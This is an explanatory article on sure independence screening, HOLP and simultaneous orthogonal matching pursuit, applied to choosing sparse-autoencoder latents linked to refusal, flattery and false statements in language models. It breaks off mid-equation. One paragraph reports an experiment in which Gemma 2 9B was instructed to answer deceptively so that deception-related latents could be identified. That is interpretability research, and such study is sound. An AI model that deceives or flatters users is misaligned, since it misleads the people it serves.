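# Sure independence screening and shared sparsity for selecting neural network features linked to several behaviours

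## Networks, activations and the problem of choosing a few features

Feature selection in statistics means picking, from many measured variables, the few that bear on some outcome. A language model produces an enormous number of internal quantities each time it processes a text, and researchers who want to know why it refuses a request, flatters a user or states something false would like to examine only a handful of them. Two statistical methods for feature selection are sure independence screening (SIS), which ranks variables by how strongly each one correlates with the outcome and keeps the highest-ranked, and simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit (SOMP), which builds one small set of variables for several outcomes together. Both have been proved to choose correctly under certain conditions, but whether those proofs apply to a neural network depends on what the variables are and how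 they arise.

### How a transformer computes

Most current language models are transformers. Text enters as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a lookup table turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model with about two billion parameters, the vector has 2,304 entries, the figure given in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026). The model has 26 layers, and each layer adds something to the vector and passes the sum on. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step for layer $\ell$ as

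$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

leaving out some rescaling. The running total $h$ is the residual stream. Since the layers only add, the stream after layer 20 equals the original token vector plus everything the first 20 layers contributed. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

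The attention part of a layer consists of several heads that run in parallel. For each token, a head computes a weight for that token and every earlier one, then takes a weighted sum of vectors derived from those tokens. This moves information from one token's vector to another's. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part consists of neurons and handles each token separately. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream's entries, applies a nonlinear function and outputs a single number, its activation. It then multiplies a fixed vector by that activation and adds the result to the stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*).

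### Directions, superposition and sparse autoencoders

The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network represents a concept as a direction in the space of activations. If $\phi$ is the direction for "this text is in French", the projection $\phi^\top h$ measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of $\phi$ to the stream should push the output towards French. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version, in which every concept has such a direction, from a weak one, in which some do. The language models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B are clear counterexamples to the strong version because they place the days of the week on a circle. The weak version has many supporting cases, though the results depend heavily on how the researcher defines the concept. For example, in a network trained on moves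 from the board game Othello, linear readouts told "my" stones from "your" stones with 99% accuracy, but black stones from white ones with only 62 to 75%.

Superposition is the further hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than the stream has dimensions. A space of 2,304 dimensions has room for only 2,304 mutually perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular, with some interference between them. *Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates this interference with five directions spaced evenly in a plane. When two neighbouring concepts are both present, reading off the first gives 1.31 instead of 1. The interference is tolerable while few concepts are present at once. How well a concept can be recovered also depends on the kind of readout. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses two on-off features stored in a single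 dimension with opposite signs. No linear readout explains more than half the variance of either feature, but a readout that sets negative values to zero becomes nearly perfect as the features grow rarer.

Superposition became the leading explanation for why single neurons often respond to unrelated things, and it led much of the field to study learned directions instead of neurons, but it is now disputed. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that it was wrong for InceptionV1, the image network that much of the early work relied on. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among MLP neurons. So the case for learned directions is stronger in the residual stream than in the MLPs.

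A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train to untangle the stream. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, define it by two equations:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

In their smallest version for Gemma 2 2B, the first equation turns the 2,304 numbers in a stream vector $x$ into 16,384 activations, one for each latent, or entry in the autoencoder's learned list. The function $\sigma$ sets values below a threshold to zero. The second equation rebuilds $x$ as a sum of 16,384 directions, each weighted by its latent's activation. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the number of non-zero latents, $\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|f(x)\|_0$, so few latents are active on any one token. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical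 Units of Analysis* (2025) reports about 43 active latents out of 16,384 for one such autoencoder.

Lieberum and colleagues prefer "latent" to "feature" because a learned direction need not match any concept that the model uses. The latents also miss part of the signal. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured a normalised reconstruction error of 0.21 for one layer of Gemma 2 9B. Roughly a fifth of the signal there is lost, and no method that selects among latents can recover it.

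### The selection problem as a table

Gemma Scope covers all 26 layers of the 2B model, which gives 26 × 16,384 = 425,984 latents. Labelled prompts are much scarcer. Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2025), in *CorrSteer*, for example, worked with this set of latents and about 4,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. The data form a table with $n$ prompts as rows and $p$ candidate features as columns, followed by $K$ further columns of behaviour scores, the numbers that record how far each behaviour occurred. With invented values it looks like this:

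| Prompt | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | … | Latent 425,984 | Refused | Flattered the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.1 | … | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | … | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| … | … | … | … | … | … | … |
| 4,000 | 1.4 | 0 | … | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The columns could instead hold neurons or the outputs of attention heads. A latent has an activation on every token, so the researcher must reduce each prompt to one number per latent, such as the value on the last token or the largest value on any token. If 43 of 16,384 latents are active on a typical token, then under the last-token rule an average column is non-zero on only ten or eleven of the 4,000 prompts, and any correlation computed from it depends on those few prompts.

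The standard way to find which columns matter is to regress a score on all of them at once, choosing coefficients $b$ to minimise $\|y - Xb\|^2$, where $X$ is the table of activations and $y$ the score. This needs more rows than columns. With $p = 425{,}984$ and $n = 4{,}000$, the vectors $v$ for which $Xv = 0$ fill a space of at least 421,984 dimensions, and adding any of them to $b$ leaves every prediction unchanged. The same predictions can therefore come from a coefficient of 5 or −5 on some latent. If the rows are linearly independent, the regression also fits the scores perfectly, even after they have been shuffled. Testing each column separately at the usual 5% level doesn't help much either, since some 21,000 would pass by chance if every one were noise.

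Assuming sparsity makes the problem solvable. Suppose only $s$ columns have non-zero coefficients in the true model; statisticians call this set the support. If $s$ is 20, and no 40 columns are linearly dependent across the 4,000 prompts, then without noise only one set of 20 can reproduce the scores exactly. Compressed sensing is the theory of recovering sparse vectors from few measurements. Shi and colleagues cite its corresponding result, that on the order of $s\log(p/s)$ measurements suffice. Here that is about 200 times an unspecified constant, so 4,000 prompts might well be enough. But the result holds for columns that are random or similarly well-behaved, and activation columns are not. What one layer adds to the residual stream tends to persist into the next, so latents in neighbouring layers can be nearly identical.

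Training a sparse autoencoder makes few latents active on a given token. This does not guarantee the sparsity that the regression requires, which is that few latents matter for a given behaviour across all prompts. That is a claim about the model and has to be checked. Even where it is true, the support still has to be found, and there are about $10^{94}$ ways to choose 20 columns from 425,984.

Hence the appeal of looking at one column at a time. The marginal correlation of a column is its correlation with the score, ignoring every other column. Its coefficient in a joint model is the change in the predicted score when that column moves and the others stay fixed. To see how the two differ, scale every column to mean zero and variance one and let $y = \sum_k \beta_k x_k + \text{noise}$, with the noise independent of the columns. Then

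$$\mathrm{cov}(x_j, y) = \beta_j + \sum_{k \neq j} \beta_k\,\rho_{jk},$$

where $\rho_{jk}$ is the correlation between columns $j$ and $k$. The sum is what the column borrows from its neighbours.

Suppose a standardised latent A responds to weapon words, a standardised latent B responds to requests for harmful instructions, and their correlation is 0.8. If refusals depend on B alone, with coefficient 1, A still has a covariance of 0.8 with refusal and ranks near the top. If A also has a coefficient of −0.8, perhaps because many harmless questions about history or games mention weapons, its covariance becomes −0.8 + 0.8 = 0. The ranking then places A among the irrelevant latents, even though it is in the support and has a large coefficient. *Ultrahigh dimensional variable selection* (2008) reports that Fan and Lv proved the ranking keeps every important variable with probability close to one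 under certain conditions on a linear model. Those conditions have to exclude cancellations like this one.

### Prediction, representation and cause

A selected latent might predict the behaviour, meaning that its activation helps to tell which prompts will produce that behaviour. It might represent a concept, meaning that it is active when the concept is present in a text and inactive otherwise. Or it might cause the behaviour, meaning that changing its activation while the model runs, which researchers call an intervention, changes the output.

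A latent can easily predict a behaviour without representing or causing it. If the prompts that drew flattery all happened to contain "I think", a latent for first-person opinions would predict flattery, even though it represents opinions and switching it off might change nothing. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tested separately what latents in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet represent and what they cause. For a Golden Gate Bridge latent, they checked whether strong activations occurred on text about the bridge, and then whether altering the activation changed what the model wrote.

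Tiwari and colleagues measured how much the latents that predict a behaviour can differ from those that cause it. They instructed Gemma 2 9B to answer deceptively and gave it factual statements to label true or false. They then ranked 16,384 latents by how closely each one's direction aligned with a probe, a linear readout of truth from the activations, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to each latent. The top 100 latents in the two rankings had 12 in common. Subtracting latents that ranked high on both lists from the residual stream flipped up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for latents that ranked high only on the probe list and 1% for random ones.

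Some of that gap arises because the researchers chose the first group partly by how sensitive the answer was to each latent. When they ranked latents on half the statements and tested them on the rest, the gap narrowed to 12% against 8.5%. The probe ranking also ignored how active each latent was on the actual prompts, whereas a correlation reflects it. When the researchers took activity into account, the selected latents flipped 17.6% of answers. The experiment is therefore evidence against inferring causes from a probe's weights, and less direct evidence against ranking by correlation.

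Probes can also miss activations that affect a model's output. In image transformers that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found positions in the middle layers where swapping the activations changed the count, although probes could recover little about the count from them. This error is worse for a screening method because nobody will test a latent that the ranking discarded, while a useless latent on the shortlist only adds one more experiment.

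Switching off each of the 425,984 latents in turn on 4,000 prompts would take about 1.7 billion runs of the model, which is impractical. Ranking the latents by correlation needs only the 4,000 runs that filled the table. Whether this ranking can cut the list to a few hundred without losing the latents that matter depends partly on what "matter" means. In the proofs, a variable matters if it has a non-zero coefficient in a true linear model, whereas a researcher usually means that changing it would change the behaviour.

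## Sure independence screening in linear regression

Researchers ranked variables by marginal correlation long before anyone had worked out when this was safe. Geneticists, for example, commonly tested thousands of genes one at a time and carried only the best-scoring ones into a fuller analysis. Fan and Lv (2008), in *Sure independence screening for ultrahigh dimensional feature space*, gave conditions under which the shortcut works in a linear model,

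$$y = X\beta + \varepsilon .$$

Here $X$ is the table with $n$ rows and $p$ columns, most entries of $\beta$ are zero, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The method is called "independence" screening because it scores each column separately. "Sure" refers to the sure screening property, which means that the probability that the method keeps every variable in the support tends to one as $n$ grows.

### The procedure

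SIS centres every column at zero, rescales it to a standard deviation of one and computes

$$\omega = X^\top y .$$

The entry $\omega_j$ is the sample correlation between column $j$ and $y$, multiplied by a factor that is the same for all columns. The method keeps the $d$ columns with the largest $|\omega_j|$. Fan and Lv suggest $d = n-1$ or $d = n/\log n$, with the natural logarithm. For the 4,000 prompts in the earlier example, that means 3,999 or 482 latents. Both values of $d$ are below $n$ because $n$ rows cannot determine more than $n$ coefficients, although a longer shortlist never lowers the chance of keeping the support.

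A slower method then selects among the remaining predictors. One option is the lasso, which penalises the sum of the absolute values of the regression coefficients and so sets many of them to exactly zero. Another is SCAD (smoothly clipped absolute deviation), whose penalty levels off for large coefficients and so hardly shrinks them.

Computing $\omega$ takes on the order of $np$ operations. For 4,000 prompts and 425,984 latents, that is about 1.7 billion multiplications, which take a few seconds on an ordinary computer.

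A comparison with ridge regression makes clear what SIS ignores. Ridge regression minimises the squared error plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared coefficients, and its solution is

$$\omega^\lambda = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y .$$

The matrix $X^\top X$ holds the correlations between columns. As $\lambda$ grows, the term $\lambda I$ dominates it, and $\lambda\omega^\lambda$ approaches $X^\top y$. SIS therefore ranks columns as ridge regression would in the limit of an infinite penalty. Fan and Lv consider this an advantage because a heavy penalty makes the estimate less noisy. But it also discards all information about which columns duplicate or offset each other.

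If $y$ takes only two values, such as "refused" and "complied", $\omega_j$ is proportional to the difference between column $j$'s means in the two groups. Fan and Lv point out that when the groups are the same size, ranking by $|\omega_j|$ is equivalent to ranking by the absolute value of the two-sample t-statistic. The same holds for unequal groups if the t-statistic uses a pooled variance, because then $t_j = r_j\sqrt{(n-2)/(1-r_j^2)}$, where $r_j$ is the sample correlation, so $|t_j|$ rises with $|r_j|$.

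Chance alone produces large correlations when a table has many columns. Fan and Lv simulated 500 tables of 60 rows whose columns were independent normal variables. With 1,000 columns, the largest correlation between any two exceeded 0.5, and with 5,000 it tended to be larger. Chance correlations between combinations of columns can be larger still. Iain Johnstone, commenting on the paper, calculated that with 100 rows, the best-matching combinations of one set of 10 variables and another set of 20 unrelated variables correlate at about 0.71.

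Using more prompts makes chance correlations much smaller. If all 425,984 latents were independent normal noise, the largest correlation with a score across 4,000 prompts would be about 0.075, and a latent would need a correlation of roughly 0.05 to make a shortlist of 482.

### The conditions and the theorem

Fan and Lv state four conditions. Here $S$ is the support, $\Sigma$ is the population correlation matrix of the columns, and $c$ and $C$, with or without subscripts, are unspecified positive constants.

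Condition 1 limits the number of columns:

$$p > n, \qquad \log p = O(n^{\xi}) \ \text{ for some } \xi \in (0,\, 1-2\kappa).$$

So $p$ may grow exponentially in a power of $n$, but that power must be smaller when the signals are weaker. Condition 3 defines $\kappa$, which measures how weak the signals are.

Condition 2 concerns the shape of the data. The noise is normal, and the vector $z = \Sigma^{-1/2}x$, a row of the table with the correlations between columns removed, has a spherically symmetric distribution, so that no direction is special. The table $Z$ of such rows must also have what Fan and Lv call the concentration property. For every part $\tilde Z$ of it with $n$ rows and $\tilde p > cn$ columns,

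$$P\left\{\lambda_{\max}(\tilde p^{-1}\tilde Z\tilde Z^\top) > c_1 \ \text{ or } \ \lambda_{\min}(\tilde p^{-1}\tilde Z\tilde Z^\top) < 1/c_1\right\} \le e^{-C_1 n},$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ and $\lambda_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest eigenvalues. In words, the rows have comparable lengths and none is nearly a combination of the others. Normal data have this property.

Condition 3 concerns the strength of the signal:

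$$\mathrm{var}(Y) = O(1), \qquad \min_{i\in S}|\beta_i| \ge \frac{c_2}{n^{\kappa}}, \qquad \min_{i\in S}\left|\mathrm{cov}(\beta_i^{-1}Y, X_i)\right| \ge c_3 .$$

Important coefficients may shrink as the data grow, but no faster than $n^{-\kappa}$. The last inequality rules out cancellation by requiring the covariance of an important variable with $Y$, divided by the variable's own coefficient, to stay away from zero. This ratio is $1 + \sum_{k\ne i}\beta_k\rho_{ik}/\beta_i$. For the weapon-word latent of the previous section, it equals $1 + 0.8/(-0.8) = 0$.

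Condition 4 limits how much variation the columns share:

$$\lambda_{\max}(\Sigma) \le c_4 n^{\tau}.$$

This eigenvalue is the largest variance that a weighted sum of the columns can have when the squared weights add up to one. It is 1 if the columns are uncorrelated. If every pair has correlation $\rho$, it is $1+(p-1)\rho$, which is 500.5 for 1,000 columns and $\rho = 0.5$.

Theorem 1 then states that if $2\kappa+\tau<1$, there is some $\theta < 1-2\kappa-\tau$ such that a shortlist of size $d \approx c\,n^{1-\theta}$ satisfies

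$$P(S \subset \text{shortlist}) = 1 - O\left\{\exp\left(-\frac{C n^{1-2\kappa}}{\log n}\right)\right\}.$$

The shortlist has to grow faster than $n^{2\kappa+\tau}$, so weaker signals and more shared variation both require a longer shortlist. With $\kappa = 0.2$, $\tau = 0.3$ and $n = 4{,}000$, $n^{2\kappa+\tau}$ is about 330. The constants are unknown, so the formula gives a rate of growth, not a recommended $d$.

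The upper limit on $\xi$ in Condition 1 came partly from the discussion of the paper. Harrison Zhou and Xihong Lin, who understood the result to hold for any $\xi > 0$, tried it on an example with $e^{n^\xi}$ independent columns, only one of which had a nonzero coefficient, $n^{-\kappa}$. The largest noise score is then of order $n^{(\xi-1)/2}$, which exceeds the signal once $\xi > 1-2\kappa$. Fan and Lv replied that they had inspected their proof more closely and found that the limit was needed.

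### Why few variables can outrank an important one

The proof bounds the number of columns that can score at least as high as the weakest important column. If the squared scores of all columns add up to 1,000 and the weakest important column has a squared score of 10, at most 100 columns can score at least that high. So the proof needs a lower bound on the important columns' scores and an upper bound on the sum of all squared scores.

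The lower bound uses the decomposition $\omega = X^\top X\beta + X^\top\varepsilon$. The expected score of an important column is $n\,\mathrm{cov}(X_i,Y)$, which is at least of order $n^{1-\kappa}$ under Condition 3. Fan and Lv use spherical symmetry to bound the random interference from the other columns by $c\sqrt n\,|W|$, where $W$ is standard normal, so the interference is only of order $\sqrt n$. The signal is therefore of larger order than the interference when $\kappa<1/2$. The probability that $c\sqrt n\,|W|$ exceeds a threshold slightly below the signal, $n^{1-\kappa}/\sqrt{\log n}$, is about $\exp(-Cn^{1-2\kappa}/\log n)$, which gives the theorem's error rate.

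For the upper bound, a typical noise score has a square of order $n$, so $p$ of them add up to about $np$. Shared variation can raise this by a factor of $n^\tau$, and with high probability $\sum_j\omega_j^2 \le Cn^{1+\tau}p$. Dividing the total by the square of the smallest important score gives

$$\#\left\{k : |\omega_k| \ge \min_{i\in S}|\omega_i|\right\} \;\le\; \frac{C\,n^{1+\tau}p}{(n^{1-\kappa})^2} = \frac{C\,p}{n^{1-2\kappa-\tau}} .$$

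If $2\kappa+\tau<1$, the fraction of columns that can rank above the weakest important one shrinks as $n$ grows. That fraction of $p$ may still be far more than $n$, but the same bound applies again to the columns left after each cut. Dropping columns never changes the order of the rest, so a series of cuts keeps the same columns as a single cut to the final size. About $\log p/\log n$ rounds are enough to reduce the number of columns below $n$, and the error probabilities of so few rounds have a very small sum.

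### How long the shortlist has to be

Fan and Lv measured how many columns SIS had to keep to include every important variable. Their first simulation used independent normal columns. With 200 rows, 1,000 columns and 8 important variables, keeping about 50 columns was enough with high probability. With 800 rows, 20,000 columns and 18 important variables, it took about 500. The paper describes $n/\log n$ as a safe size in both settings, but that rule gives only 37 and 119, which looks too small, particularly for the larger table.

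Running SCAD on the variables kept by SIS gave models with a median of 15 variables in the smaller setting and 37 in the larger, about twice the true numbers. The lasso without screening selected 62.5 in the smaller setting and could not be run in the larger one with the computing power and software available to the authors. In the discussion, Cun-Hui Zhang showed that the difficulty without screening was partly due to the algorithms used. Zhang applied a penalty similar to SCAD to all 20,000 columns, without screening, and recovered exactly the 18 true variables in 91% of runs. In that setting, SIS reduced computation but was not needed for accuracy.

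The paper's only real data set contained measurements of 7,129 genes in 72 leukaemia patients. Trained on 38 of the patients, SIS followed by SCAD selected 16 genes and misclassified the leukaemia type of one of the other 34. An established method that used 21 genes misclassified two. Christoforos Anagnostopoulos and Dimitris Tasoulis asked how many of the 16 genes experts considered important, and Fan and Lv answered that they could not check. The example therefore supports using SIS to aid prediction but does not show whether it found the right genes.

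### A variable that cancels out

To test SIS where its conditions fail, Fan and Lv constructed the model

$$Y = 5X_1 + 5X_2 + 5X_3 - 15\sqrt{\rho}\,X_4 + \varepsilon .$$

All columns are standard normal. $X_4$ has correlation $\sqrt\rho$ with every other column, and all other pairs have correlation $\rho$. The covariance of $X_4$ with $Y$ is then

$$\mathrm{cov}(X_4,Y) = 5\sqrt\rho + 5\sqrt\rho + 5\sqrt\rho - 15\sqrt\rho = 0 .$$

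With $\rho = 0.5$, the coefficient of $X_4$ is about −10.6, twice the size of the others, but its marginal correlation with the response is zero. An irrelevant column $X_j$ also has covariance $3\times5\rho - 15\sqrt\rho\sqrt\rho = 0$ with the response, so marginal correlation can't separate $X_4$ from the noise columns. The three other important columns are easier to find because each has covariance $5 + 10\rho - 15\rho = 2.5$.

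The correlations arise if every other column is a mixture of $X_4$ and a private part, $X_j = \sqrt\rho\,X_4 + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,W_j$. Substituting this into the model gives

$$Y = 5\sqrt{1-\rho}\,(W_1+W_2+W_3) + \varepsilon ,$$

and $X_4$ disappears. The outcome depends only on the private parts of $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$, and the regression needs $X_4$ in order to subtract the part they share. Since $Y$ is fully independent of $X_4$, no statistic computed from these two columns alone could detect it, however sophisticated.

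Fan and Lv ran 200 simulations for each combination of rows and columns, with $\rho=0.5$. Each percentage is the share of runs in which the method's selection included all four variables.

| Columns | Rows | SIS | Lasso | Iterative SIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 2.5% | 0% | 100% |
| 100 | 50 | 49% | 36% | 100% |
| 100 | 70 | 74% | 91.5% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 20, 50 or 70 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

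The successes of SIS with 100 columns and 50 or 70 rows mean little, because it kept roughly half or two thirds of the columns. With 1,000 columns, both SIS and the lasso failed every time.

Iterative SIS, the method in the last column, first applies SIS and then SCAD or the lasso to select a small set of variables. It regresses $y$ on this set and computes the residuals, the part of $y$ that the regression does not explain. Then it screens the remaining variables against the residuals instead of $y$ and adds the new selections to the set. It repeats these steps, stopping before the set reaches $n$ variables.

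Suppose the first round picks $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$. Without $X_4$ in the model, their coefficients are 1.25 each instead of 5. The residual is $Y - 1.25(X_1+X_2+X_3)$, and its covariance with $X_4$ is $0 - 3\times1.25\times\sqrt{0.5} \approx -2.65$. $X_4$, which had zero covariance with $Y$, now has the strongest signal of the remaining columns. The irrelevant columns also have a covariance of about −1.88 with the residual, because they are correlated with $X_4$. Iteration therefore ranks $X_4$ first in this example, but with a modest lead over the irrelevant columns.

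If each round adds just one variable, the procedure is a form of matching pursuit, a greedy method used in signal processing for the same kind of problem. Fan and Lv did not prove a counterpart of Theorem 1 for iterative SIS, and they left open how far it relaxes the conditions. The original version also could not discard a variable once it had chosen it. *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space* (Fan and Lv, 2009) describes an improvement by Fan, Samworth and Wu that refits each candidate together with the variables already in the set, then lets the penalised regression delete any of them.

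### Objections at the Royal Statistical Society

Fan and Lv presented the paper to the Royal Statistical Society in April 2008, and the journal printed the discussion with it. Several discussants reran the simulations and found that the perfect results of iterative SIS were fragile. Gareth James and Peter Radchenko used the simpler model $Y = 5X_1+5X_2+5X_3+\varepsilon$ with 20 rows, 1,000 columns and correlations of 0.5, for which iterative SIS with SCAD had found all three variables in every run. When they replaced SCAD with the lasso, iterative SIS found all three in 18% of runs, below the 56% that Fan and Lv had reported for the lasso without iteration. With 50 rows the difference almost vanished.

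Elizaveta Levina and Ji Zhu noticed that the signal in these examples had 40 to 200 times the variance of the noise. They used 50 rows and the lasso version, and raised the noise until it roughly equalled the signal. Iterative SIS then found all three variables in none of 100 runs, compared with all 100 at the original noise level. With 100 rows, it found them in 23 runs. Behaviour scores from a language model may well be closer to the noisy case.

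Sylvia Richardson and Leonardo Bottolo objected that nearly all pairs of columns in the simulated examples of iterative SIS had the same correlation, whereas real genetic data have blocks of related variables. They took 1,421 genetic markers from 29 inbred lines of rats and simulated an outcome that depended on three of them. Iterative SIS with the lasso selected 28 markers and missed one of the three completely, while a Bayesian search through many possible models ranked the true model first. Fan and Lv replied that a longer shortlist would have helped, and that markers with large scores next to a true marker should count as the same genetic location. They based this reply on the discussants' plots and did not rerun the analysis.

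Other objections concerned the distribution of the data. Richard Samworth simulated rows with heavier tails than the normal distribution and found signs that the concentration property fails for them. Fan and Lv (2017), in *Sure Independence Screening*, report that Lv later proved the property for a wide class of elliptical distributions, a family that includes the normal. Extreme values can also distort the correlations. Ursula Gather and Charlotte Guddat used a model in which $Y$ was $X_1$ plus a little noise, with 70 rows and 1,000 columns. SIS always kept $X_1$ in the original data, but kept it in only 7% of runs after they added a large constant to 10% of its values. A version of SIS based on medians still kept $X_1$ every time. This matters for sparse autoencoder latents, which are zero on most prompts and occasionally large, though the effect depends on whether the large values coincide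 with the behaviour.

Peter Bühlmann questioned the ranking because a large marginal correlation is weak evidence that a variable belongs in the model. When variables are correlated with each other, many that don't belong also have large marginal correlations. He proposed using small correlations to rule variables out instead. This requires an assumption called partial faithfulness, which says that a variable's coefficient is zero if its correlation with $Y$ is zero, either on its own or after accounting for some set of other variables. A procedure can then discard variables step by step, accounting for larger and larger sets. This handles false positives better, but like the ranking, it would lose $X_4$, which violates the assumption.

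The most basic criticism was that a small true model may not exist. Christian Robert thought it implausible that a single subset of variables explains the data when $p$ is much larger than $n$, since many subsets will predict equally well. J. S. Marron expected that the number of active genes could exceed the number of samples. Nicholas Longford suggested that the variables form a pyramid, with a few strong ones at the top and increasingly many weak ones below. Fan and Lv conceded that limited data cannot distinguish between many of the models and said that their asymptotic results describe an ideal situation.

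Fan and Lv's answer to a related question from Peter Bickel is more useful in practice. Bickel wanted a guarantee that screening keeps every potentially important variable when several small models fit equally well. Fan and Lv argued that SIS suits this aim better than stricter methods because it tends to keep correlated variables together. On that view, a shortlist with many near-duplicates is acceptable as long as a later step sorts them out.

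### Repairs within the linear model

Cancellation usually involves variation that many columns share, so one remedy is to remove some of that variation before ranking. Fan and Lv suggested simple transformations. For example, a study with children's weights at ages 2, 9 and 18 could use the weight at age 2 and the gains from 2 to 9 and from 9 to 18, which are less correlated than the three weights.

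Barut, Fan and Verhasselt (2012), in *Conditional Sure Independence Screening*, start from a set of columns the researcher already believes are relevant. They fit a separate regression for each remaining column, using that column and the starting set, and rank the remaining columns by their coefficients. Their main example has 2,000 columns with pairwise correlations of 0.5. Five columns have coefficient 3 and a sixth has −7.5, so the sixth column's covariance with $Y$ is $5\times3\times0.5 - 7.5 = 0$. Each irrelevant column has a covariance with $Y$ of $7.5 - 3.75 = 3.75$. SIS therefore does worse than chance, ranking the sixth column below nearly all the irrelevant ones. Over 10,000 simulations with 100 rows each, conditioning on the first five columns gave the sixth a clearly larger coefficient than the irrelevant ones.

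Conditioning on five randomly chosen irrelevant columns also made the hidden variable visible. That seems odd at first, but these columns contain the shared component as well, so including them in the regression removes much of it. For $m$ remaining columns with common correlation $r$, Barut and colleagues show that conditioning on $q$ others reduces the largest eigenvalue to

$$(1-r) + r m\,\frac{1-r}{1-r+rq}.$$

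With $m = 1{,}000$ and $r = 0.5$, conditioning on five variables reduces the largest eigenvalue from 500.5 to about 84. A smaller eigenvalue allows a shorter shortlist.

Barut and colleagues present their theory as a formal justification of iterative SIS. It justifies the method only partly, because it takes the conditioning set as given, while iterative SIS chooses the set from the same data. Cancellation can also still occur with conditioning, so screening will miss a variable whose contribution happens to vanish when fitted alongside the chosen set.

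Wang and Leng (2015), in *High-dimensional Ordinary Least-squares Projection for Screening Variables*, avoid choosing a set at all. Their method, HOLP, goes to the opposite end of ridge regression from SIS and lets the penalty shrink to zero. With more columns than rows, the limit is

$$\hat\beta = X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}y ,$$

which is the smallest coefficient vector that fits the data exactly. HOLP ranks the columns by $|\hat\beta_j|$. Many of these estimates will be poor as estimates, but screening only needs the important ones to come out larger than the rest.

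To see why they might, ignore the noise and replace $y$ with $X\beta$. SIS then ranks the entries of $X^\top X\beta$, and HOLP those of $X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}X\beta$. In both cases a matrix mixes the true coefficients, and the less it mixes them, the better. Decomposing the table as $X = VDU^\top$, where the diagonal matrix $D$ holds the strength of each independent pattern of variation in the rows, gives

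$$X^\top X = UD^2U^\top, \qquad X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}X = UU^\top .$$

SIS weights each pattern by its squared strength, so a pattern that all columns share dominates the scores, whereas HOLP weights all patterns equally. In a simulated table with 50 rows, 1,000 columns and pairwise correlations of 0.6, Wang and Leng found that the diagonal entries of the HOLP matrix were much larger than the off-diagonal ones, which preserves the ranking.

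HOLP has the sure screening property without the condition on marginal correlations, but Wang and Leng instead require a bound on the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$. If that ratio grows like $n^\tau$ and the number of important variables like $n^\nu$, the main term in their error bound has the same form as in Theorem 1, $e^{-Cn^{a}/\log n}$, but with $a = 1-(2\kappa+5\tau+\nu)$. The proof therefore works only if $2\kappa+5\tau+\nu<1$. The coefficient of $\tau$, which reflects correlation between columns, is 5 here and 1 in the requirement $2\kappa+\tau<1$ for SIS. Two identical columns make the smallest eigenvalue zero and the ratio infinite, so the theory does not cover near-duplicate latents in neighbouring layers.

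The proof that HOLP can do without marginal correlations does not cover the $X_4$ example, the best-known case in which they vanish. All columns in that example share a component, so the largest eigenvalue grows in proportion to $p$, and therefore at least as fast as $n$, which breaks the eigenvalue conditions of both theorems. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so methods can work even when the conditions do not hold. For example, SIS found all of $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ in 87% of runs on the simpler three-variable model with 50 rows, 1,000 columns and correlations of 0.5.

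HOLP takes on the order of $n^2p$ operations, or about 7 trillion for the table of latents. That is 4,000 times as many as SIS takes, but still feasible. Centring the columns makes $XX^\top$ impossible to invert, so Wang and Leng recommend adding a small ridge penalty in practice.

Fan and Lv preferred the infinite penalty because the unpenalized estimate is noisy when $p$ exceeds $n$. *Sparse Data-Driven Random Projection in Regression for High-Dimensional Data* (2023) cites a later finding that weakens this argument. For prediction from real data with many columns, the best ridge penalty can be zero or even negative, because the many low-variance directions already act as a penalty. Whether the same holds for ranking variables probably depends on how noisy the scores are.

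*Conditional variable screening via ordinary least squares projection* (2019) combines the two repairs, using prior knowledge about some variables and the HOLP approach for the rest. It mentions two genes that earlier researchers had found to correlate strongly with the type of leukaemia. Variables already known to matter, like these genes, can form the conditioning set.

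## Simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit and its use on attention heads

SIS and its repairs choose variables for one outcome at a time. A researcher who has scored the same 4,000 prompts for refusal, flattery and false statements could screen three times and compare the shortlists, but noise would make the lists differ even if the three behaviours depended on the same latents. If the researcher assumes shared sparsity, meaning that several targets depend on the same small set of variables with different coefficients, it makes more sense to choose that set using all the targets together. Tropp, Gilbert and Strauss (2005) proposed simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit (SOMP) for this purpose in *Algorithms for Simultaneous Sparse Approximation Part I*. They designed it for signal processing, where the targets might be several noisy observations of one signal.

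With $K$ targets the linear model becomes

$$Y = XB + \text{noise},$$

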